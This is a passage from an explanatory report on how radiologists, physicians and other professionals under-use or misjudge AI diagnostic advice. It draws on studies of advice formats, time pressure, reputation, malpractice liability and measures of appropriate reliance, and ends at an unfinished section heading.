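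Results varied widely among radiologists, and 48% improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI, which fits the overconfidence explanation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

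Underweighting can't explain all of these results. Someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough may fail to correct a decision, but won't make it worse, given the evidence available. Yet CheXpert's predictions did make radiologists less accurate in some situations, mainly when the prediction was uncertain or when the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this harm to the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example is a radiologist whose 30% estimate comes from a hazy patch on the X-ray, and the AI flags the disease because of the same patch. The AI may be 90% accurate across all patients, but suppose that among patients with such a patch, it flags 95% of those who have the disease and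 60% of those who don't. The flag is then only about 1.6 times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, and the right answer is 40%, not 79%. A radiologist who overlooked the overlap but gave the AI only a quarter of its apparent weight would arrive at 43%, because the two mistakes nearly cancel.

Overlooking the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can also push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having it. If the radiologist can see a patch for which the AI usually gives a much higher figure, 30% is surprisingly low and a reason to become less worried. A radiologist who only compares it with 10% will become more worried instead. When CheXpert's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than they had without it, whereas the ideal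 reader would have reported lower ones.

The researchers predicted what would happen to readings if radiologists overlooked the overlap, sorted the readings by that prediction, and compared it with what happened. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (0 for absent, 1 for present), and the average error across the study was 0.22.

| Predicted effect of the AI if radiologists overlook the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change for the ideal reader |
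|---|---|---|---|
| Improves accuracy | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Could go either way | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Reduces accuracy | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, add up to almost zero because the radiologists improved considerably in a quarter of the readings but lost that gain in the rest. The ideal reader's error would have fallen by about 0.08, roughly a third of the average error.

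Just telling radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore not help much, because it would increase their gains where they had been moving in the right direction but also their losses where they had been moving in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

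They leave open whether this applies to generative AI. CheXpert gives a number with no reasons, while a chatbot can also describe the evidence for its answer, which might help a doctor see where that evidence overlaps with their own. But when a doctor pastes in a case, the model works from the same facts the doctor has already read. A matching diagnosis from the model should therefore count for less than one from a colleague who examined the patient separately.

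### Filtering advice through existing knowledge

The radiology experiment shows how much weight professionals gave an AI but not how they decided on that weight. *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in which physicians described how they had used GPT-4's answers. These appear to be the same 22 interviews as in the study of what physicians type into the chatbot. According to Siden and colleagues, the team recruited partly from participants in earlier trials but did not require prior participation.

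Kerman and colleagues describe the physicians' approach as "physician as filter". The physicians treated the chatbot as one more source of information and relied on their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of its answer were relevant. How much they trusted an answer depended on what they already knew about the subject. But they found the chatbot useful for suggesting possibilities they hadn't considered.

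In another interview study, *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany similarly said they typically worked out their own ideas first, then used a language model to check or challenge them. One, who used it to look for diagnoses they had missed, said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

This is a sensible way to use a source that is sometimes wrong, and it works well when a doctor knows about a disease but hasn't thought of it. In the case of the man with painful toes and a net-like rash, a doctor who knows about cholesterol embolism but has overlooked the catheter procedure will probably recognize the diagnosis as soon as the chatbot suggests it. The doctor accepts the suggestion because they already know enough to confirm it.

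But suppose the doctor wrongly believes that cholesterol embolism always weakens the pulses in the feet. This patient's pulses are normal, so the doctor rejects the suggestion and, having checked it, feels more certain of vasculitis. The doctor has judged the advice using the same false belief that ruled out the right diagnosis. Professionals who judge advice by what they already believe will tend to reject advice that would correct their mistakes and accept advice that repeats them.

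In Yaniv's third study, knowledgeable students could tell helpful advice from misleading advice, but only to some extent. The computer generated advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from each student's guess, so that half of it pointed toward the truth and half pointed away. When the advice was far from their own guess, knowledgeable students gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed toward the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away. Even when it was helpful, they moved only about a quarter of the way toward it. Less knowledgeable students gave distant advice slightly more weight when it was misleading (0.34) than when it was helpful (0.29). Zhang's students, who answered questions in 25 academic subjects, did not give right advice significantly more weight than wrong advice.

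The interviews can't show how often physicians filter out good advice, because they record physicians' own accounts of their thinking. A physician who has rejected a correct diagnosis usually remembers it as a bad suggestion. Kerman and colleagues found that physicians were especially wary when the chatbot gave no references. References could help when a physician's memory is the problem, because they provide something else to check a suggestion against, but the CORA study showed that they have to be good.

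## Presentation, time, reputation and liability

A doctor can judge an AI's advice fairly and still not act on it, because of how it is presented, a lack of time, or worry about colleagues' opinions or being sued. Not all of these could have affected the trials described so far. In a study with written cases, presentation can still matter, but no patients are waiting and none can sue.

### A list of diagnoses or one reasoned answer

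Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how much the format matters. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups saw GPT-4's answer in different formats:

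- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought

The researchers generated the answers in advance, so no radiologist had to write a prompt, and they left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over the control group (points, 95% confidence interval) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
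|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns show ranges because the rates varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct. For the list, those columns refer to its first item.

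Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. GPT-4 alone still outscored every group, so this study links how AI advice is presented to a measured gap between professionals and the AI.

The table gives a rough upper limit on how far radiologists fell short of GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and radiologists gave a different answer 6% to 9% of the time in those cases, which put them 5 to 7 percentage points behind GPT-4. With a single diagnosis, the same calculation gives a loss of 7 to 14 points. The overall shortfalls could have been smaller, because radiologists could gain points in the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

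Radiologists did poorly with the list even though it contained the right diagnosis just as often as the reasoned answer did. The right diagnosis came first in 13 cases, came second in three, and was missing in four. Radiologists still had to choose from the list, and when the first diagnosis was wrong, most chose it anyway. Suppose a chatbot answers the case of the man with painful toes by listing vasculitis first and cholesterol embolism second. A doctor who already suspects vasculitis will probably stop at the first line. An explanation of how the recent catheter procedure points to cholesterol embolism is harder to skip, and the doctor can check each step.

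Another reason, Spitzer and colleagues suggest, is that a list of five looks complete. They cite 1970s research in which people tended to overlook missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. A radiologist who sees five named diseases may not think of a sixth. Length does not explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoned answers 189, so the wordiness some physicians complained about in interviews applied to both.

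The researchers also believe that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but the evidence is mixed. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw the list, but no less often than those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a single diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

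Two attempts to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice had different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoned answer than with either alternative. But in cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in all three formats, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with the reasoning, 90% with the single diagnosis and 78% without AI. This comparison leaves out cases in which the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it may miss some of the benefit. Still, it suggests that the list's main weakness may have been what GPT-4 put at the top, not how radiologists read lists. The custom system in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also listed five diagnoses, and physicians who used it scored within a few points of the AI.

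Nobody recorded what the radiologists would have answered without advice, so the study can't provide a RAIR or an RSR. Some of those who "followed" GPT-4 would have given the same diagnosis anyway. Hospitals also can't find the best format just by asking doctors, since radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful.

### When asking takes too long

The radiologists in that study had the advice on the screen. In a hospital, a doctor often has to open a program and wait for an answer while other patients need attention.

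*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *Nature Medicine* trial in a busy emergency department of SHAKED, a system that combines several language models to support clinical decisions. For four weeks, one unit had the system and a parallel unit did not, with 1,138 patients between them. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study period.

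Physicians also used the system less as their shifts went on. Each additional hour worked reduced the odds of opening it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Use fell both over the course of a shift and over the four weeks. Yesil attributes the four-week decline to fatigue during shifts, but a physician who is exhausted at the end of one shift usually starts the next one rested, so tiredness can't easily explain why use was lower in the last week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have decided that the answers weren't worth the effort. The hourly decline could also have causes other than fatigue, such as physicians spending the end of a shift on patients they had already assessed.

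Physicians continued to use the system selectively. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Yesil interprets this as physicians saving the system for complex decisions where it would help most.

Skipping the AI to save time can be sensible. Suppose consulting it takes three minutes, it is right in 60% of the cases that the doctor would get wrong, and the doctor adopts two-thirds of its right answers, about the rate in the CORA study. If the doctor gets 95% of routine problems right, consulting the AI corrects a mistake in 5% × 60% × 2/3 = 2% of them, or one for every 150 minutes of consulting. If the doctor gets only 60% of difficult problems right, it corrects a mistake in 16% of them, or one for every 19 minutes. Wrong advice that the doctor accepts would make both figures worse. For routine problems, a doctor with a full waiting room could easily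 do more good by spending the 150 minutes on patients.

If the missed disease is deadly, even one correction in 50 cases may be worth the time. The doctor also has to recognize which cases are difficult. A doctor who is confidently wrong will classify the case as routine and not ask for a second opinion, even though it would help most in those cases.

The emergency trial links time to usage but not to accuracy. It found no difference in how long patients stayed (4.9 hours in both units), and the summary does not compare the physicians' diagnoses with the system's. Many of the skipped consultations would only have confirmed what the physician already thought, so the drop in use from 68% to 30% could have reduced accuracy a lot or hardly at all.

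Time pressure can even increase reliance on an AI, as it did in the pathology study. Following the advice was the quick option for the pathologists because it was already in front of them, whereas asking for it in the emergency department would have taken extra time.

### What colleagues think

A doctor may also worry that colleagues will see using AI as a sign of weakness, and there is good evidence that they do. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, read about a doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in all three versions, but the control group's version did not mention AI. In the other two, the doctor either relied on generative AI as the main tool for the decision or used it only to verify a decision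 already made.

| How the doctor used AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's healthcare experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Relying mainly on AI lowered the doctor's clinical skill rating by more than two points, and using it only to verify lowered the rating by a little under one. The clinicians who gave these ratings still scored AI slightly above the midpoint of the scale for making clinical assessments more accurate, and scored a version customized for their institution higher.

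This incentive pushes doctors to avoid AI, hide their use of it, or form their own opinion before asking. But the penalty may not be specific to AI. The study did not include a version of the story in which the doctor consulted a colleague or a textbook, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who asked for any kind of advice seemed less competent. The sample was also limited to clinicians from one health system who chose to respond to an invitation sent to about 4,000 people. Most importantly, the study measured what clinicians thought of a fictional colleague, not whether doctors reject good advice to protect their reputation.

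*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) did test this, though with 450 hired online freelancers, not doctors. They categorized images with the help of AI recommendations. An HR evaluator would review their results, and the best workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. For some workers, the evaluator saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For others, the evaluator also saw how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation, and the workers knew this.

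Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its recommendation 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those whose reliance was private. The visible group's accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Workers in that group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to follow. Both groups had the same kind of AI help, so visibility alone widened the gap between the workers' accuracy and the AI's by 2.7 points.

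All the workers knew that the evaluator was instructed to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Following good recommendations was therefore the best way to impress the evaluator, but workers were still reluctant to do so. Almog told a third group that the evaluator knew about their strong track records, but this did not make them more willing to follow the recommendations either.

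The workers seem to have feared that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. At the end of the job, each could choose a trait for the employer to praise on their public profile. More than twice as many chose confidence in their judgment when the profile would also show how much they had used the AI. The fear had some basis. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, and each rater's pay depended on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with. On average, they penalized a worker slightly more for three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer.

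The Almog experiment shows that concern about reputation can reduce accuracy, but reputation affects doctors' careers differently from freelancers'. In the 2024 diagnostic trial, the graders didn't know who had used GPT-4, so doctors had little reason to try to impress them by rejecting its advice. Reputation may matter more in a hospital, where a supervisor can see which doctors always agree with the AI.

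### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

Legal scholars have warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following AI. Courts usually compare a doctor's decision with standard care, so a doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation and harms the patient might seem especially likely to be held liable.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether jurors reason this way in an experiment with about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI advised either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a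 higher rating means less blame.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians. It included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
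|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but its other figures show that this is a misprint.)

In 2020, US adults rated the doctor 1.22 points higher for agreeing with the AI than for giving the same dose against its advice, whichever dose it was. Doctors who gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice got the most blame. When the AI advised the nonstandard dose, refusing it did not make the doctor safer. The 2020 participants thought refusing was slightly less reasonable than accepting, and participants in the later samples rated the two about equally.

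So potential jurors' judgments give doctors a reason to follow AI advice for standard care and no clear reason to reject unusual advice. If doctors responded to these incentives, they would reject good advice less often and underperform the AI by less.

Among US adults in 2023, agreement with the AI raised the rating by only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, although Tobia and colleagues had expected the incentive to follow AI to grow as its use became more common. The participants came from a different survey panel, so opinions may not have changed that much. Both experiments also used a single cancer case, without the competing expert witnesses that jurors would hear in a real trial.

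Doctors may not know how jurors would judge them, and their own view of the law is what affects their decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) interviewed ten physicians, and all ten worried that relying too heavily on AI, without thinking critically about the diagnosis, could count as negligence. One also worried about having to document whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. These doctors mainly worried about following AI, while the people in the experiments mainly blamed doctors for overruling it. Ten interviews can't show how common these fears are, or whether they cause doctors to refuse good advice.

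Greater liability might not have a consistent effect on AI use either. In the theoretical model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate, for fear of being sued. When liability is high, AI companies have a stronger incentive to make their products accurate, and physicians may then use AI too much. No one has shown that real hospitals behave like this model.

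### The radiologist who misses what the AI found

Overruling an AI looks particularly bad when the AI has found something dangerous. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleeding, compared with just over 56% when the case description did not mention AI and 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too.

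Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI wrongly reported that a scan was clear. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it when they learn that it isn't.

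Radiologists have an incentive to report whatever the AI flags. Doing so would prevent some of the errors they now make by rejecting good advice, but it would also lead them to report false alarms. Jurors in the brain case saw the harm from a missed abnormality but not the harm from an unnecessary test. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a member of the research team points out that after a false alarm, patients face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up care, which also raises healthcare costs for everyone.

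Radiologists may be able to protect themselves from liability by reading the scan before they see the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested this by giving 282 mock jurors another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The mistake and the harm to the patient were always the same, but 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result on display, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

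Jurors may see an extra reading before the radiologist consults the AI as a sign of care, but it could make the radiologist less willing to accept the AI's findings, as the veterinary study suggested. The mock-juror studies measured blame, not accuracy, so they can't show whether reading first would increase the shortfall in practice. Concern about reputation also pushes doctors to decide before consulting AI, since colleagues thought better of a doctor who used it only to check a decision already made.

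## When rejecting the AI's advice is reasonable

Time pressure, liability and concern about their reputation can keep doctors from acting on AI advice they believe. Doctors can also overrule an AI because its advice seems wrong, and they may have good reasons to think so even when the advice is right. Similarly, it is sensible to carry an umbrella when the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain, even if it stays dry.

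RAIR and RSR measure only how decisions turned out. Under-reliance is a fault only when the person had sufficient reason, given what they knew at the time, to accept the advice they rejected. A hospital that retrains doctors for every rejection that turned out wrong will also retrain some who decided well but were unlucky.

### Who is right when a doctor and an AI disagree

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a lesion is malignant. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 75%, and their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

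- Only the AI is right in 90% × 25% = 22.5% of cases.
- Only the doctor is right in 10% × 75% = 7.5% of cases.

The doctor and the AI disagree in 30% of cases, and the AI is right in 75% of those. A doctor who knows only these averages should follow the AI every time.

Doctors usually do know more, or think they do, and that can change the answer:

| Situation | Doctor's accuracy | AI's accuracy | AI right when they disagree |
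|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Doctor is truly 95% reliable on this kind of case | 95% | 90% | 32% |
| Doctor feels 95% sure but is right 80% of the time | 80% | 90% | 69% |
| Doctor has reason to think the AI is only 60% accurate | 75% | 60% | 33% |

A doctor who is 95% reliable on a kind of case is right to reject the AI's advice, even though the AI will be correct in about a third of these disagreements. A doctor who feels 95% sure but is less reliable is overconfident, and will usually be wrong to reject it. The doctor in the last row is reasoning correctly from a low estimate of the AI's accuracy. If the AI is in fact 90% accurate, this doctor is uninformed and will be wrong in three out of four disagreements.

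A researcher who sees only the final answers can't tell whether a doctor who rejected the AI's advice was overconfident, uninformed about the AI's accuracy, or truly reliable. Telling an overconfident doctor that the AI is 90% accurate won't help if they already know it. They need to see how often their own confident answers are wrong. An uninformed doctor needs to see the AI's track record, and a truly reliable doctor should carry on as before.

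Real errors are rarely independent, because hard cases are hard for everyone. This makes the more accurate party an even better bet. Each case that both get wrong takes one potential win away from each side, which hurts the side with fewer wins more. In the CORA study, independent errors would have made the AI right in about 74% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right. The actual figure was 78%, since the physicians and CORA were both wrong more often than chance would predict. (If a question has more than two options, both can also be wrong in different ways. That lowers each side's chance of being right but doesn't change which side is more likely to be.)

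### What outcomes leave out

Even a doctor with perfect judgment would get less than perfect scores on RAIR and RSR. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 1,000 cases of familiar diseases with 95% accuracy and 1,000 cases of unfamiliar diseases with 55% accuracy. An AI is 90% accurate on both groups, and its errors are again independent of the doctor's.

| | Familiar diseases | Unfamiliar diseases |
|---|---|---|
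| Both right | 855 | 495 |
| Only the AI right | 45 | 405 |
| Only the doctor right | 95 | 55 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 45 |

If the doctor knows all these rates, and nothing else separates one case from another, the best policy is to keep the first answer for familiar diseases and follow the AI for unfamiliar ones. This gives 1,850 right answers out of 2,000, 50 more than the AI gets alone. Yet the doctor's RAIR is 90% and the RSR only 63%. Judged by outcomes, the doctor wrongly refused advice 45 times and wrongly accepted it 55 times, but training could not have prevented any of those 100 errors.

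Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this kind of marking outcome-graded reliance. Strategy-graded reliance instead depends on whether following the AI had the better expected result. Outcome grading also rewards luck. The overconfident doctor in the earlier example is right in 31% of disagreements with the AI, and each of those cases counts toward a good RSR.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues at Northwestern University, raises the further objection that the same experimental result can lead to opposite diagnoses, which call for opposite remedies. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that they relied on it too little. Researchers who graded such experiments by outcomes sometimes concluded instead that the main problem was accepting wrong advice,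 which they called over-reliance.

Outcome grading also counts every mistaken rejection equally. Overruling an AI that had a 51% chance of being right barely lowers accuracy on average, while overruling one that had a 95% chance lowers it a lot. If neither the person nor the AI knew anything, how often the person followed the advice would not affect accuracy, but outcome grading would still count many mistaken rejections and mistaken acceptances.

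Outcomes are still useful in aggregate. One rejection that turns out wrong is weak evidence of poor judgment, but if 69 of a doctor's 100 rejections turn out wrong, those rejections were a bad bet as a group. A doctor who has seen that tally can no longer claim not to have known. Strategy grading is also imperfect, because someone has to decide what the doctor could have known. Raees and Papangelis note that there has been little research on whether any of the usual measures of reliance is valid across fields.

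### Relying too little, or on the wrong occasions

Guo and colleagues want to separate two ways of losing accuracy: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following it on the wrong occasions. They start with a person's reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare three scores:

- the best score anyone could reach with the information available
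- the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does, but on the best occasions
- the person's actual score

The drop from the first score to the second is the reliance loss, and the drop from the second to the third is the discrimination loss. "Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad.

The doctor with 2,000 cases shows how this works. The doctor and the AI disagree 600 times, and the best policy follows the AI in 460 of those, a reliance level of 77%. Here is how other policies compare:

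| Policy in disagreements | Follows the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it on unfamiliar diseases only | 77% | 1,850 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow it | 100% | 1,800 | 50 | 0 |
| Follow it 77% of the time, at random | 77% | 1,730 | 0 | 120 |
| Follow it on half of the unfamiliar diseases | 38% | 1,675 | 175 | 0 |
| Follow it 38% of the time, at random | 38% | 1,615 | 175 | 60 |

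The doctor in the third row trusts the AI exactly the right amount but still gets 70 fewer correct answers than it does. Encouraging this doctor to trust the AI more would help only by making them act like the doctor in the second row. To reach 1,850 correct answers, the doctor has to learn when to follow the AI and when to reject its advice. The doctor in the fourth row already knows this and just needs to follow the AI more often on unfamiliar diseases.

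(The paper divides both losses by the most that a person could add to the better of the two parties working alone, which is 50 answers here. On that scale, the third doctor's discrimination loss is 2.4.)

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers answer questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved the workers' answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal's team suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team also found that workers followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more.

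In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict, mostly because they chose better when to follow it. This is a little surprising, since the accuracy figure is the same for every review. Perhaps people who knew the figure overruled the AI only when they had strong evidence of their own.

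In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So answering first brought them closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI, but did not help them judge when to rely on it.

The framework has two limits that matter for medicine. It assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a doctor who reads both and thinks of a third diagnosis. The best possible score is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, because a computer searching for the best policy can memorize whether the person or the AI was right in each one, and the benchmark again relies on hindsight. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then checked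 their conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases.

Finally, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a discrimination loss doesn't show whether the person misjudged the AI's chance of being right, like the uninformed doctor, or their own, like the overconfident one.

### Judging a particular rejection

Whether a doctor had good reason to reject an AI's advice depends partly on the track record the doctor had seen. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues knew that their AI was right about 80% of the time, whereas the CORA physicians had no such figure. Rejecting CORA's advice was therefore easier to defend, even if the rejections were no more accurate. The doctor's own accuracy matters just as much, because it has to be compared with the AI's, but few doctors know how often they are right about a given disease.

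Rejecting the AI's advice can also be reasonable when the doctor knows something the AI wasn't told, such as a finding from the physical exam. If the doctor of the man with painful toes asks a short question about rashes and the chatbot suggests vasculitis, a doctor who remembers the catheter procedure is right to be skeptical. The AI's 90% accuracy might apply only to complete cases, and its accuracy might be 60% for cases described in a single line. Rejecting the answer is then reasonable, though the problem is that the question left out relevant facts. But the doctor can usually type in the extra fact and see whether the advice changes. This reason mostly doesn't apply in a trial where the physician pastes in the whole vignette, because the AI then has the same information about the patient.

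Professionals need to check their confidence against their results. If a doctor writes down "95% sure" on 100 cases, about 95 of those answers should be right. If only 80 are, the doctor should have deferred to a 90% accurate AI on these cases, even though they felt the safest (see the table above). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this problem an illusion of competence that can keep people from relying on an AI appropriately.

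Even a doctor whose confidence is accurate should be less confident when an AI disagrees. A doctor who is right in 95% of the cases where they feel 95% sure is right in only 68% of those where the AI gives a different answer. The first diagnosis is still more likely to be right, so keeping it is reasonable, but a doctor who still feels 95% sure has ignored the AI's advice.

That remaining doubt matters when one error is much worse than the other. Let missing a disease be ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the AI reports the disease and the reliable doctor sees none, there is still a 32% chance that the patient is ill, so the doctor should treat the patient despite probably being right. (This assumes that the rates are the same whichever party reports the disease.)

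The same reasoning can justify overruling an AI that is probably correct. Suppose the AI predicts no disease and the average doctor predicts disease. The AI is right in 75% of such disagreements, but a 25% chance of a dangerous disease is well above the 9% cutoff, so the doctor should treat. RAIR would count three out of four of these decisions as refusals of good advice. Guo and colleagues avoid this by scoring decisions based on how much harm each error does.

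### Advice that is cheap to check

If a two-minute check would show whether the AI's advice is right, a doctor has little excuse for rejecting it unchecked. Without a check, the reliable doctor is more likely to be right by keeping a first diagnosis than by accepting the AI's, but will still be wrong in 32% of such cases.

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Their clearest example is a maze. If the AI's answer is only that a path runs from the entrance to the exit, the person must either trust it or solve the whole maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is much quicker than finding it, as in many hard mathematical problems.

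Most explanations that researchers have tested show how the AI reached its answer but not whether the answer is right. For example, an AI that judges whether a review is positive might highlight the words that influenced it most. People tend to feel reassured when those words look sensible, and they often explain them away when they look odd.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the AI's explanation made it possible to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people had done as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

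The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some of the decisions were close. For example, they counted written reasons for an answer about a long text as allowing verification when the person could question the AI about them, but not in a study where the person couldn't. That distinction may well be right, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have drawn the line elsewhere.

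A check can also expose a flaw in the AI's argument without showing that its conclusion is wrong. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. Likewise, a doctor who finds a flaw in an AI's argument for cholesterol embolism has not ruled out the disease. The flaw is a reason to give the advice less weight, but doctors can easily mistake it for proof that the diagnosis is wrong.

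More recent experiments support the view that explanations often change how much people follow an AI without helping them judge when to follow it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more good advice (higher RAIR) when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But people also accepted more bad advice with these example-based explanations than with no explanation, lowering RSR by somewhere between 1% and 25%.

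*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations slightly raised the share of appropriate decisions, by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when they saw the advice broken down by type of input. But as far as the experiment could tell, explanations increased people's tendency to follow wrong advice about as much as their tendency to follow right advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have raised overall reliance on the AI, like a move from one reliance level to another in the 2,000-case example. This helps when the AI is usually right and people follow it too rarely.

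Looking at the underlying evidence may be a different habit from reading an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the AI's explanations said they relied on the AI more, while those who made more use of the evidence said they relied on the AI less. This is only a correlation, so the evidence may have made people skeptical, or people who were already skeptical may have looked for it.

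### Doubt about one model may not apply to another

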